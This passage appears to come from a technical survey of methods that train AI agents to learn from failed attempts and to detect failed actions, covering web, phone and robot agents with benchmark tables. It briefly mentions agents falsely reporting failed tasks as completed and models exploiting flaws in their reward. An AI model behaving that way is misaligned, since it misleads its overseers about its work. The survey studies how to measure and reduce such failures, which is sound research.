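- Extra rounds eventually lowered the scores. In AlfWorld, a second round left the agent worse than the baseline. Song and colleagues blame overfitting, because the preferred attempts come from the same fixed expert set every time.
- ETO needs a reasonably competent agent to start with. Without the expert stage, it lowered Llama-2's WebShop score from 17.9 to 12.5. Training on the model's own successes raised the score to 48.4, and ETO after that brought it to 51.2.
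- Comparing single actions instead of whole attempts cut the WebShop score to 8.3. The researchers had judged each action by the final reward, which is a poor guide to whether a particular step was right. Gentler settings avoided the collapse but still gave only 62.8, just below the baseline.

In *Co-Evolving Agents*, Jung, Padhi and colleagues (2025) attribute the overfitting to failures that are too easy to tell from successes. When these failures are paired with expert successes, an agent can lower its loss by imitating the few expert attempts more closely, without learning what separates a near miss from a success. They therefore train a second agent to produce failures that are harder to tell from successes. This agent learns to prefer the higher-scoring of two failed attempts, and the main agent learns from the failures it produces.

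In one WebShop task, the user wanted a machine-washable curtain of a given size for under $60. In a typical failed run from ETO, the agent chose the right size, then bought an early search result without checking whether the curtain was washable, and scored 0.50. The failure agent checked the size, price and washability, and narrowly failed with a score of 0.75. In ScienceWorld, near misses, which Jung and colleagues define as failures scoring above 0.6, rose from 5.4% to 14.1% of the generated attempts.

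With Llama-2 7B, the method scored 66.7 to ETO's 63.0 in WebShop, 62.0 to 55.5 on new ScienceWorld variations, and 53.8 to 49.4 on database queries. With Qwen3-4B, the gain on database queries was about ten points. The main agent also learned from more kinds of pairs than under ETO, so the amount of data was not equal. To check whether a second agent helps regardless of what it learns, Jung and colleagues trained it towards success instead, and the WebShop score was 62.8, about the same as ETO alone.

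### Keeping the good steps of failed attempts

In a hand check of 20 attempts, Slinko and colleagues classified at most 24% of the steps in failed attempts as mistakes. Their method, step rejection fine-tuning, excludes the bad steps from the loss:

loss = sum over steps of w × (−log probability of the agent's action, given everything before it)

The weight w is 0 for steps that a critic model labels harmful, and 1 for all others. As in RoTS, the harmful steps stay in the history. The table shows how many SWE-bench Verified bugs Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fixed after different kinds of training.

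| Training data | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| 5,000 successful attempts | 30.9% |
| 5,000 failed attempts | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed attempts, harmful steps excluded | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts | 28.5% |
| Same 10,000, harmful steps excluded from failed attempts | 32.2% |
| Same 10,000, harmful steps excluded from all attempts | 29.4% |

Adding whole failed attempts to the successful ones lowered performance by 2.4 points, which suggests that the model copied bad steps. Excluding the harmful steps from the failures, on the same 10,000 attempts, raised it by 3.7 points. The net gain over training on successes alone was only 1.3 points and required twice as many attempts. This gain is uncertain because two models that differ only in their random training seed are 1.1 points apart on average. The comparison on failures alone, which pools several training runs and holds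 the data equal, shows a benefit of about one point.

Excluding harmful steps from the successful attempts should have helped too, but in the last row it lowered the score by 2.8 points. The critic may have flagged the wrong steps. On 444 steps that the researchers had labelled by hand, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. *SWE-Lego* (2026) describes a filter that needs less compute because it doesn't use a critic. The filter searches the terminal output for error messages and excludes the responses that caused them, except when the agent was reproducing a bug or running tests, where errors are expected. This added over two points.

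To find the useful steps in an attempt by GPT-4, Lan and colleagues have the smaller agent continue from five evenly spaced points in it. If GPT-4 failed the task but the agent can complete it from one of these points and not from the start, GPT-4's actions up to that point probably helped, so they go into the training data. If the agent succeeds from one point but fails from the next, GPT-4 probably made a mistake in between. If the agent then succeeds from a later point, GPT-4 must have recovered, so the training data include the recovery but not the mistake. These inferences are rough because the agent gets only one try from each point in a round and may succeed or fail by luck. The method also requires an environment that the trainer can set to any state.

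One example shows why recovery needs its own training. A user wanted a black wall lamp. An older GPT model opened a table lamp's page by mistake, noticed the error and went back to the search. The smaller agent could complete the same task from the start, but when the researchers placed it on the table lamp's page, it did not go back.

The next table gives the share of tasks that Llama 3 8B completed after each kind of training. The column headings give the number of expert attempts available, including failures.

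| Training method | WebShop (11,338) | WebShop (2,835) | ScienceWorld (2,120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 46.4% | 39.6% | 61.0% |
| All attempts, unlabelled | 37.2% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| NAT | 37.2% | 40.4% | 54.0% |
| ETO | 42.0% | 37.8% | 57.5% |
| Rejection sampling, six runs per task | 53.6% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
| Exploring Expert Failures | 58.4% | 46.8% | 68.5% |

Exploring Expert Failures beat the best baseline by about five or six points. Both methods had six runs per task in each round, so the comparison controlled for the amount of exploration but not for the number of training examples. Adding failed attempts from GPT-3.5 raised the WebShop scores further, to 62.0% and 50.0%, but required almost twice as many runs.

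Lan and colleagues got worse results from NAT and ETO than the methods' inventors reported. Both methods did worse than training on successes alone in the larger WebShop set and in ScienceWorld. The conditions were different, since Lan and colleagues used a newer base model and made ScienceWorld harder by banning teleport actions. NAT had helped most in the earlier experiments when successes were scarce, and here too it beat training on successes alone only in the smaller WebShop set. Adding whole failed attempts, labelled or not, will probably not help much when trainers already have thousands of successful ones.

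### Turning failures into new practice tasks

*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses failures to choose what the agent practises next, rather than as examples to imitate. During reinforcement learning, a language model regularly reviews a sample of failed attempts alongside the correct actions and lists recurring mistakes. Another model then writes tasks that are likely to provoke those mistakes. For example, if a customer-service agent keeps choosing the wrong version of a product, the new tasks feature products with similar names that differ in size or colour. To ensure that a task is solvable, the system first carries out a valid series of tool calls and then writes a customer request to match.

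Without further training, Qwen3-4B completed 66.4% of the tasks on Tau2-Bench Retail, a benchmark of simulated requests to an online shop. Reinforcement learning on general practice tasks raised this to 69.0%, and SENTINEL raised it to 74.9%. The share of tasks completed in all three trials rose from 43.2% to 47.4% with the general practice tasks and to 51.2% with SENTINEL.

SENTINEL helped less when the model had already learned from 2,872 demonstrations. It raised the share of tasks that model completed from 74.3% to 78.1%, a gain of 3.8 points instead of 8.5, while general practice lowered it to 68.1%. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that general practice can lead a strong model to repeat tool calls or exploit flaws in the reward. During training, the mistakes that SENTINEL targeted changed from missing actions to subtler faults, such as changing an order without asking the customer to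 confirm. However, the researchers do not report whether the two methods used the same number of practice tasks or training updates, and they tested only one model in one kind of shop.

### Whether these agents can recognise failures

All six methods were evaluated on task success, and none was tested for whether training on failures teaches an agent to recognise them. Higher task success doesn't show that it does, because an agent can improve by avoiding mistakes that it would still overlook if it made them.

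Lan and colleagues came closest to measuring whether an agent recognises its mistakes. They recorded how often successful attempts involved going back to the search, which their agent did more than the baselines. An agent that goes back has usually judged a product unsuitable, so this is some evidence that it recognises mistakes. But counting only successful attempts leaves out the mistakes that the agent never noticed, and they did not report how often it abandoned suitable products (false alarms).

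These training methods give only limited reason to expect that an agent will learn to recognise its own failures. In NAT, the label comes before the attempt, so the model learns to produce an attempt that fits the label and never has to infer the label from the attempt. In SENTINEL, a separate model with access to the correct actions diagnoses the failures, and the agent sees only the resulting tasks. SENTINEL's main reward is also zero for a failed task whether or not the agent admits the failure. Step rejection fine-tuning and Exploring Expert Failures are more promising because they train the agent to act well with a mistake in its history. However, the agent might learn only to press the back button on certain kinds of page, and it may still report success when no such response is available.

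Two of the methods, ETO and NAT, might produce a usable detector as a by-product. ETO raises the ratio π/π_ref for successful attempts relative to failed ones, so a low ratio on a new attempt could be a sign of failure. A researcher could also compare the probabilities a NAT model assigns to an attempt under the two labels. Neither Song and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report an AUROC for such a score, so it is unclear whether either score would detect the agent's own failures.

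Even a drop in false successes would not show that an agent had become better at recognising failure. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks and reports half of those failures as completed. Training then cuts its failures to 30. If it still misreports half of them, false successes fall from 20 to 15, but its detection rate is still 50%. If the ten failures that disappeared were all ones it used to admit, false successes stay at 20 and its detection rate drops to 33%.

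In a proper test, researchers would show the agent a mix of failed and successful attempts before and after training, ask it which had failed, and report both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Wu and colleagues' test of single phone actions was close to this, and their model did well only after training on examples in which it had to judge whether an action had worked. None of the six methods uses such examples or rewards the agent for judging an attempt correctly.

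## Checking each action against its intended effect

Trainers can also target the judgement itself, one action at a time. An action-level check runs straight after an action, so it can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. On phones and computers, the usual method compares the screen before the action with the screen after it:

1. The agent records what the next action should achieve.
2. The agent acts, and the system keeps a screenshot from before and one from after.
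3. A checker, which may be the agent itself or a separate model, looks for the intended effect in the second screenshot and uses the first to confirm that the change is new.
4. The checker judges whether the action worked and gives a reason.
5. If the action worked, the agent continues. If not, it uses the reason to choose a different action.

In the alarm example, the agent taps Save and records that the app should return to the alarm list, with a 7:00 alarm switched on. The screenshot from before the tap shows the time picker set to 7:00, and the one from after it shows the permission prompt. The action fails the check because the prompt is open instead of the alarm list. The agent can then grant the permission and tap Save again. Without a record of the intended effect, the checker could detect only that the screen had changed, which also happens after wrong taps.

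### Local effect and valid step

An action can do exactly what the agent intended and still be useless for the task. In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a checker to judge both whether an action had its intended local effect and whether the result was a valid step towards the user's goal. An action must meet both conditions to pass.

| Action in the alarm task | Local effect | Valid step | Verdict |
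|---|---|---|---|
| Open the time picker | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Swipe a list that doesn't move | No | No | Fail |
| Open the stopwatch | Yes | No | Fail |
| Choose 7:00 p.m. | Yes | No | Fail |

Opening the time picker passes the check even though no alarm is set yet, because the agent needs the picker to choose a time. Choosing 7:00 p.m., the wrong time, would also pass if the checker looked only at local effects, since the picker shows the time the agent entered. A checker that also has the user's request can catch the error.

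Q-Reflector is a separate model with 8 billion parameters that works alongside the agent. Its input is the task, the action and its stated purpose, up to five earlier actions, and the two screenshots. It writes the conditions the action needed, then the effect it should have, then a comparison with the screenshots, and finally a verdict. It therefore states the expected effect before judging the outcome, but it receives both screenshots at once, so only its instructions keep the second one from influencing the expectation.

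After a failed check, the agent's next input includes the reason for the failure and advice not to repeat the same coordinates or text. In one test, an agent had to set a phone's brightness to the minimum. It swiped the settings list in the wrong direction, and the list didn't move. Without the checker, it repeated the swipe seven times before trying the search function, and finished at step 15. With the checker, it swiped the other way at the next step and finished at step 7.

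Guo and colleagues collected only 880 actions for training, by running an existing phone agent on 45 tasks in 40 apps. GPT-5.2 judged each action first, and the researchers corrected its judgements against the screenshots. They labelled 368 actions (42%) as failures.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on complete written checks, followed by more fine-tuning on checks written by GPT-5.2. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts, with 2.5 points for passing a valid action and 2 for flagging a failed one. A false alarm cost 2.5 points and a missed failure cost 2. If p is the probability that an action failed, the average rewards are:

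reward for flagging = 2p − 2.5(1 − p)

reward for passing = 2.5(1 − p) − 2p

Flagging is the better choice only when p is above 5/9 (about 56%), so this reward discourages false alarms. The last stage was preference training on 559 pairs of correct and incorrect checks of the same action.

The researchers tested each stage on 1,082 hand-checked actions from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks.

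| Training so far | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the open model Qwen3-VL-8B) | 81.0% | 33.0% | 74.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.2% | 20.9% | 81.1% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-5.2's checks | 90.4% | 30.8% | 79.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, then preference training | 76.1% | 13.2% | 81.5% |
| The same two stages in reverse order | 87.4% | 25.0% | 81.2% |

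The first stage produced nearly all of the improvement in telling failures from successes. The later stages mostly changed how readily the checker flags an action. The final version raises far fewer false alarms than the untrained model but misses more failures, about one in four.

### Building the check into the agent

Wu and colleagues trained the agent itself to check its actions, instead of adding a separate checker. They began with three practice tasks, which they mixed into the usual training on screenshots of phone apps and websites:

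- **Action verification.** The model judges from two consecutive screens whether an action achieved its stated purpose. Each of about 32,000 training pairs has a true purpose and a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the false purposes, with instructions to make them plausible to somebody who doesn't know the app.
- **Action reversal.** The model sees an action and its result, and picks the action that would undo it from several options.
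- **Mistake-informed reattempt.** The model has to find a described button on a screen. It learns which of its guesses were wrong and tries again.

Adding the practice tasks raised the detection rate from 21.6% to 93.5%. GPT-4o, a general model that Wu and colleagues tested for comparison, reached 93.1%. Accuracy on action reversal fell from 48% to 41% after ordinary interface training but rose to 94% with the practice tasks.

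The third task tests whether a model can use feedback that it was wrong. On ScreenSpot, a benchmark of finding elements on screens, the model with practice got 85.1% right at first and 89.6% after two more attempts with its mistakes marked. When it made three independent guesses instead, at least one was right in 87.4% of cases. The model without practice did worse with its mistakes marked (84.8%) than with three independent guesses (87.2%).

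The 93.5% result did not hold for an agent's real actions. When Guo and colleagues ran the practice-trained model on their 1,082 AndroidWorld actions, it caught 29.2% of the failures, with 15.2% false alarms. Their test was harder because the model also had to judge whether each action was a valid step, and the failures were ones an agent had really made. The model also had to write its checks in an unfamiliar format. It's unclear how much each difference contributed to the drop.

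The next stage taught the agent to respond to mistakes during a task. Recorded demonstrations contain few errors, so Wu and colleagues used two methods to create errors from error-free recordings.

The first is to change the stated goal again, this time for the whole task, so that a recorded action becomes a mistake. The next screen shows the real result of that mistake, and a language model writes the reasoning and action that correct it. If the correction is to go back, the method treats the earlier screen as unchanged and adds another example in which the agent makes a better attempt from there. This produced 17,557 examples.

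The second way is to insert an action that does nothing, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page. The same screenshot then appears twice, and the method adds a remark to the agent's reasoning that the last action had no effect. This produced 15,394 examples. Neither way requires a running phone, but both mostly produce errors that are visible on the next screen. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not cover deeper errors, such as bad plans.

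The last stage, online tuning, uses the agent's own mistakes. The researchers built 215 task templates across 11 apps, 135 of them easier and 80 harder. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and a program or a language model judges the results.
2. From successful attempts, the system keeps the steps that a language model judges correct.
3. In failed attempts, GPT-4o finds the first wrong action, and the system keeps the steps before it.
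4. The system then creates two corrections. One gives the right action for the screen before the mistake, and the other starts from the screen after it, recognises the mistake and responds to it.
5. The agent trains on all of these examples, and the next round includes more of the kinds of task it found difficult.

To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues trained three versions of the agent on the easier tasks for three rounds and tested them on the harder ones. The first version, which was trained without constructed errors and learned online only from its successful attempts, completed 14.6% of the harder tasks. Adding the constructed errors raised this to 23.6%, and switching to online reflection tuning raised it to 34.7%.

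These are large gains, but the comparison doesn't show how much of them came from better failure detection:

- All three versions had already trained on the practice tasks, so the comparison says nothing about whether those tasks improve success.
- Online tuning adds the right action for the screen before each mistake, which teaches the agent to avoid the mistake rather than notice it. It also adds the good steps of failed attempts, which the other two versions discarded.
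- The constructed errors increased the amount of training data by about 33,000 examples.
- The researchers did not measure how often the three versions noticed their mistakes during tasks, or how often they raised false alarms.

A version with only the corrections from before each mistake would have separated the effect of avoiding mistakes from that of detecting them. On AndroidWorld, an agent trained with all three stages completed 34.5% of tasks, compared with 33.0% for UI-TARS-7B, a similar-sized agent that had learned to correct itself from human annotations. Wu and colleagues had raised the step limit by five for every task, so this difference is weak evidence that their agent is better.

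### Prompted and trained checkers

A general model can also do the check with a suitable prompt. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits an agent's work into four roles. A manager plans, a worker acts, a reflector checks each action, and a notetaker stores information for later. The worker records its reasoning and the intended effect of each action. The reflector compares these with the screens before and after the action, and reports a failure if it finds an error message, an irrelevant page or no change when one was expected. It also explains the cause of the failure, and the manager uses this explanation to revise the plan. The notetaker saves information only after a successful action.

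The reflector has its own prompt, and the model behind it, GUI-Owl, was also trained on reflector data. Ye and colleagues had found that the reflector approved most actions, so they balanced the data and kept a failure verdict only when its feedback led to a next step that passed the check.

The system was not tested without the reflector. The full system completed 73.3% of AndroidWorld tasks, and GUI-Owl alone completed 66.4%, but the reflector may not account for the difference. The full system used a 32-billion-parameter version of GUI-Owl, while the model tested alone had 7 billion parameters. The other three roles may also have helped.

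*Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent* (Hao, Wang and Zhou, 2025) provides a cleaner test of a prompted checker. GPT-4o judges each action, and after a failure the agent goes back, removes the chosen element from its list of options and picks another. This check raised success on AndroidWorld from 40.5% to 42.1%, or about two more tasks. When the system also cut the list down to relevant elements, the check raised success from 43.5% to 47.8%. Ruling out just one wrong choice is probably more useful when few choices remain.

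Guo and colleagues compared prompted and trained checkers, giving each the same information and instructions. They paired the checkers with two open phone agents, GUI-Owl-1.5 and MAI-UI, on 117 tasks from the MobileWorld benchmark. The detection and false alarm rates come from the AndroidWorld actions. In the second row, the first figure is for GUI-Owl-1.5 and the second is for MAI-UI.

| Checker | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Tasks completed by GUI-Owl-1.5 | Tasks completed by MAI-UI |
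|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| The agent itself, in a separate call | 57.8% / 47.1% | 7.7% / 4.1% | 41.9% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.1% | 48.6% | 42.7% | 29.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.5% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 29.9% |
| The practice-trained model from GUI-Reflection | 29.2% | 15.2% | 39.3% | 29.1% |
| Q-Reflector | 76.1% | 13.2% | 46.2% | 35.9% |

Q-Reflector did best with both agents, but much of the benefit didn't require a specially trained checker. GUI-Owl-1.5 completed 20 more tasks with Q-Reflector and 15 more when it checked its own actions in a separate call. For MAI-UI, the gains were 17 tasks and 7. Self-checking worked better here than the early results on maths problems would suggest, probably because the agent had a new screenshot for each check.

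Success did not closely follow detection rates either. The practice-trained model missed 71% of failures, yet it helped GUI-Owl-1.5 as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Almost any hint might get an agent out of a loop of repeated taps. Guo and colleagues did not test random hints, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on correct verdicts. Each result comes from one scored attempt per task, so a difference of four or five tasks could be chance.

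Writing down the expected effect first seemed to help the trained checker. A version of Q-Reflector trained on the same actions without this step completed five fewer tasks with GUI-Owl-1.5 and seven fewer with MAI-UI. The prompted checkers benefited less consistently. For example, when MAI-UI checked its own actions, it completed four more tasks without this step.

### Where the check breaks

Comparing screenshots can't detect changes that the screen doesn't show. If a clock app closes as soon as the agent taps Save, the final screen may look the same whether or not the alarm was saved. Q-Reflector's instructions allow it to describe an effect as unobservable, but its verdict still has to be yes or no. Because it may pass an action only when the evidence supports success, it should flag this tap even if the alarm was saved. Opening the alarm list would be a better check. A program can sometimes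 read the phone's records instead, but Wu and colleagues needed a language model to judge some tasks because those records lacked the necessary information.

Slow screens cause a similar problem. If the system takes the second screenshot before the app has responded, a successful action looks like one that did nothing. The agent may then repeat the action, for example by sending a message or paying a bill twice. Ye and colleagues warn their agent in its instructions that apps can take time to respond, and advise it to wait and take more screenshots. Neither they nor Guo and colleagues report how often slow screens lead to wrong verdicts.

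The check also misses errors that become visible only several steps later, because each action in between can look fine on its own. Bu and colleagues found that such errors are common. Q-Reflector's short history is of limited help, because it lists up to five earlier actions without their screenshots. Guo and colleagues note that a short history can also hide the purpose of a preparatory step, which could cause false alarms.

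False alarms add up over a task. With a false alarm rate of 13.2% and independent errors, an agent that takes 15 correct actions has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. The flags also become less reliable as the agent improves and fewer of its actions fail. Of the AndroidWorld actions, 43% had failed, and about 82% of Q-Reflector's flags were correct. If only 10% of the actions had failed, 39% of the flags would have been correct.

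A false alarm after a correct tap on Save could make the agent undo its work or avoid the button it needs. Agents seem to tolerate some false alarms, since GPT-5.2 flagged almost half of the valid AndroidWorld actions and still raised success on MobileWorld. An agent can look at the screen itself and ignore a false alarm. This is less reassuring for actions that are hard to reverse, and Guo and colleagues recommend asking the user to confirm payments and deletions.

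Finally, checking every step adds a model call for each action. With GUI-Owl-1.5, Q-Reflector raised the average input per task from about 144,000 tokens (the units of text and image that a model processes) to 236,000, and the average output from about 1,900 to 8,100. But the agent also completed more tasks, so the input per completed task rose only from about 494,000 tokens to 512,000. With MAI-UI, the input per completed task fell from 1.57 million tokens to 1.28 million. These counts don't measure delay, however. The agents also failed most of their tasks without a checker. An agent that already succeeds at most tasks would still need an extra call for every action, but the checks would have fewer failures to prevent.

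## Detecting failed tasks in robots

A robot has to work out from camera images whether a cup is on a shelf, and its own arm may hide the cup. No database holds the answer, whereas a program can often check whether an alarm exists by reading a phone's records. An engineer could fit a sensor to the shelf, but only for that one task. A robot that takes instructions in everyday language may get a new task every day, so researchers train detectors that should work across many tasks.

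Robots that follow instructions often run on a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rates of these models at up to 80–90% on tasks from their training, but at 30–60% on new ones. A failure detector is therefore most useful on tasks for which nobody has collected examples.

Examples of robot failures are scarce. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) notes that most robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations. Running a robot until it fails is slow and can be unsafe, and a person then has to label the result.

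Detectors have two main designs. One uses a separate model to judge from images whether the task succeeded. The other reads signals from the policy while the robot is still moving.

### Asking a model whether the task succeeded

*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova, et al., 2023) treats success detection as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent has placed the cactus left of the sofa. The researchers called this SuccessVQA and put the questions to Flamingo, a vision-language model that takes images and text and answers in text. To create training data, people watched recordings and marked when the task was complete. The researchers then cut each recording into eight-frame clips and labeled a clip "yes" if the task was complete at the end of it. For robot arms, an attempt counted as a success only if the model answered no for the first clip and yes for the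 last, which ruled out attempts where the part was already in place at the start.

When the wording of a task or the camera view was new, the fine-tuned Flamingo beat detectors designed for each setting. But the method needed a lot of human labelling. The training set for the simulated household tasks alone contained 546,887 recordings.

Pacaud and colleagues' system, Guardian, learns from generated failures instead. They divide successful demonstrations into subtasks, such as grasping the cup. In simulation, they change the movement so that the gripper stays open, misses the object, takes the wrong object or puts the right one in the wrong place. For recordings of real robots, they keep the movement and change the instruction, or replace the final image with the first so that nothing seems to have happened. They also corrupt plans, for example by deleting a subtask or swapping two of them.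 This produced over 36,000 examples, half of them successes, and they used about 31,000 of the examples for training.

An open model with 8 billion parameters learned from these examples to compare images from before and after a subtask, write out its reasoning and give a verdict. The table shows its accuracy on three real-world benchmarks that were not in its training data. Where a benchmark has both plans and executed subtasks, the accuracy is averaged over both.

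| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated examples only | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Real recordings only | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both (Guardian) | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Training on either kind of example alone lowered accuracy on at least one benchmark, while training on both kinds raised it on all three. GPT-4o, which had no such training, matched Guardian on the executed subtasks in UR5-Fail and scored six points lower on those in the other two benchmarks.

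Across four test sets, two of them made up of generated failures, Guardian caught 76% of failed subtasks with 9% false alarms. It caught 96% of the failures in which nothing had changed, but the generated examples of these show the same image twice, which makes them easy to spot. It caught only 61% of the failures in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. A review of 300 verdicts found that most of the wrong ones began with a faulty description of the images rather than faulty reasoning. In one case, the gripper missed a plate, but Guardian reported that the gripper had picked it up.

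In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) used only one kind of failure, in which the robot does something sensible that doesn't match its instruction. They made these failures by changing the stated goal, for example by pairing a robot lifting a red block with the instruction to lift the blue one. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on simulated examples, half of them successes, then attached three small classifiers to different layers inside it. Each classifier gets one vote, and the model's own answer gets two.

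Grislain and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall, from which the detection and false alarm rates follow.

| Detector | Test | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Simulation, one camera | 94% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Simulation, one camera | 41% | 8% |
| I-FailSense | Simulation, one camera | 87% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Real robots, two cameras | 91% | 40% |
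| I-FailSense, trained only in simulation | Real robots, two cameras | 92% | 68% |
| I-FailSense, classifiers trained on real recordings | Real robots, two cameras | 79% | 30% |

Training clearly helped in simulation, where I-FailSense was 90.6% accurate. On real robots it was 74% accurate, about the same as the larger Qwen model without this training. The version trained only in simulation wrongly flagged two thirds of the successes on real robots as failures.

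I-FailSense, trained only on mismatched instructions, caught 89% of 400 failures in a second simulator, most of them control errors such as a knife slipping out of the gripper. Grislain and colleagues conclude that its training carries over to control errors. But the test set contained no successes, so the high detection rate may only reflect the model's tendency to label successes as failures. When Pacaud and colleagues tested the released I-FailSense on their three benchmarks, it judged 43% to 53% of executed subtasks correctly, about as often as random guessing would. Pacaud and colleagues developed a rival system, and their benchmarks also include failures that I-FailSense wasn't trained to detect.

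Chen (2026) fine-tuned a much larger judge, *RoboJev*, with 27 billion parameters, on 52,598 episode records, including demonstrations, real policy failures and simulated attempts. Other models labelled about a fifth of the records. Chen kept these labels only when GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol confidently agreed and Claude Opus 5.5, where it had also judged the attempt, did not contradict them. RoboJev takes the instruction, ten frames of the attempt and the last frame from any extra cameras. It gives a probability of success without written reasoning in about a quarter of a second, compared with 4.3 seconds for Guardian.

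On 268 held-out attempts by one robot model, the SO-101 arm, RoboJev's balanced accuracy was 95.2%, up from 88.1% before fine-tuning. Most of these attempts were at tasks that also appear in its training data. On the 80 attempts at two new tasks, it judged just one more attempt correctly than it did before fine-tuning (92.5% against 91.3%), and GPT-6 Astra did better with only four frames (96.3%). On 459 attempts from other labs and robots, fine-tuning did not improve the AUROC, which was 0.900 before and 0.890 after.

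The 95.2% result needs independent confirmation. Chen, an independent researcher working alone, inspected the test sets while developing the model and reports one training run of the released version. However, Chen published the individual predictions, so others can check the figures. The comparison on other labs and robots is unfavourable to RoboJev, so there is less reason to suspect that it overstates the model's performance.

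All of these judges depend on what the cameras show. When Chen had a person label 200 public robot videos, 65 were too unclear to count as a success or a failure. A single image is often not enough either. RoboJev's AUROC on the other labs and robots fell to 0.776 when it was given only the final frame from each camera.

### Reading the policy while it acts

A judge that waits until the end of a subtask may detect a failure only after it has happened, for example when a cup is already on the floor. Signals from the robot's policy can give an earlier warning. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) combines two such signals, neither of which needs failure examples for training.

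Action chunk consistency (ACC) measures whether the policy keeps to its plan. A vision-language-action model typically plans a series of movements, carries out the first few, takes new images and plans again. The new plan overlaps with the unused part of the old one, and ACC compares where the two plans would put the gripper:

mismatch = average gap between the plans / distance the new plan covers in the overlap

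If the plans differ by 2 cm during a 10 cm movement, the mismatch is 0.2. During a delicate 2 cm movement, the same gap gives a mismatch of 1. Because a robot sometimes has good reason to change its plan, ACC reacts slowly:

score = 0.9 × previous score + 0.1 × current mismatch

A single mismatch of 1 raises a score of 0 to just 0.1, but ten in a row raise it to 0.65.

Last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD) measures whether the policy's internal state is unusual. For each planned movement, the policy's last layer receives a list of numbers, the vector f, and turns it into the movement. LLMD compares f with the vectors that the policy's training data produce:

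distance = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ is the average vector for that position in the plan, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the vector usually vary. If they vary independently, a number 3 units from its average adds 9 to the distance when its standard deviation is 1, but only 1 when its standard deviation is 3. The LLMD score is the largest distance among the planned movements. These policies start each plan from random noise, which could change the vectors even if the scene stayed the same, so Seligmann and colleagues use the same noise every time they compute f.

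VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either of its scores, ACC or LLMD, exceeds its threshold. ACC works best when constant changes of plan make the robot move in rapid jerks. LLMD tends to be better when the robot keeps repeating a failed movement or uses a standard movement that doesn't suit the scene. LLMD can also detect failures sooner because it doesn't need several mismatches.

Each cell in the next table has two figures. The first is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a detector separates failures from successes (1 is perfect). The second measures how late the detector raises the alarm at different levels of precision, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the very end (lower is better). It also depends on how often the policy fails, so it is only comparable within a row. X-VLA and π0.5 are the two policies tested, and LIBERO-Plus is a set of simulated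 tasks with altered scenes.

| Task and policy | ACC | LLMD | Both (VLA-FAIL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, real robot, X-VLA | 0.83 / 0.33 | 0.90 / 0.19 | 0.91 / 0.22 |
| Kitchen, real robot, π0.5 | 0.99 / 0.17 | 0.62 / 0.33 | 0.74 / 0.28 |
| LIBERO-Plus, X-VLA | 0.96 / 0.27 | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.94 / 0.18 |
| LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 | 0.75 / 0.46 | 0.64 / 0.52 | 0.72 / 0.47 |

LLMD gave earlier warnings than ACC with X-VLA on both the drawer task and LIBERO-Plus, but ACC was better on both measures with π0.5. Combining the two signals is useful mainly because nobody knows in advance which one will suit a task. Combining them adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each plan. In the kitchen task, however, LLMD's errors made the combination much worse than ACC alone.

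Setting the thresholds is also difficult. Seligmann and colleagues set them for each real task from 20 successful runs, so one unusual run could shift them a lot. On the drawer task, VLA-FAIL detected 96% of X-VLA's failures with 7% false alarms. On a task with a mixer, it detected only 33% of π0.5's failures, with no false alarms.

Both signals can miss a failure that the policy carries out smoothly. If the robot confidently puts the wrong cup on the shelf, its plans may agree and its internal state may look normal. Seligmann and colleagues name ignored instructions and confident stops as weak points, and suggest adding a vision-language model to catch them. I-FailSense was designed to detect this kind of error, but its results on real robots suggest that a vision-language model won't catch all of them either.

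Gu and colleagues also read the policy's last layer, but their detector, SAFE, learns from failures as well as successes. They noticed that when a policy was failing, its internal vectors moved into the same region whatever the task. In one run, the vectors stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot, and then moved into it. SAFE is a small neural network that learns to recognise this change. One version gives each moment a value between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total. Training raises the total for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones, so the trainer has to label whether each run failed but not when it went wrong.

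SAFE's alarm threshold changes over the course of a run. Gu and colleagues set it from successful runs using conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps the false alarm rate below a chosen limit if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Runs on a new task may well not meet that condition.

### New tasks and new robots

A detector trained only on successes may treat anything unusual as a failure. This matters less for a robot that repeats one job, but a new task looks unusual even when it goes well. Gu and colleagues tested this in simulation by keeping some tasks out of the detector's training. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over the three combinations of policy and benchmark on which they ran all three methods.

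| Detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, adding up values over time | 0.84 | 0.80 |
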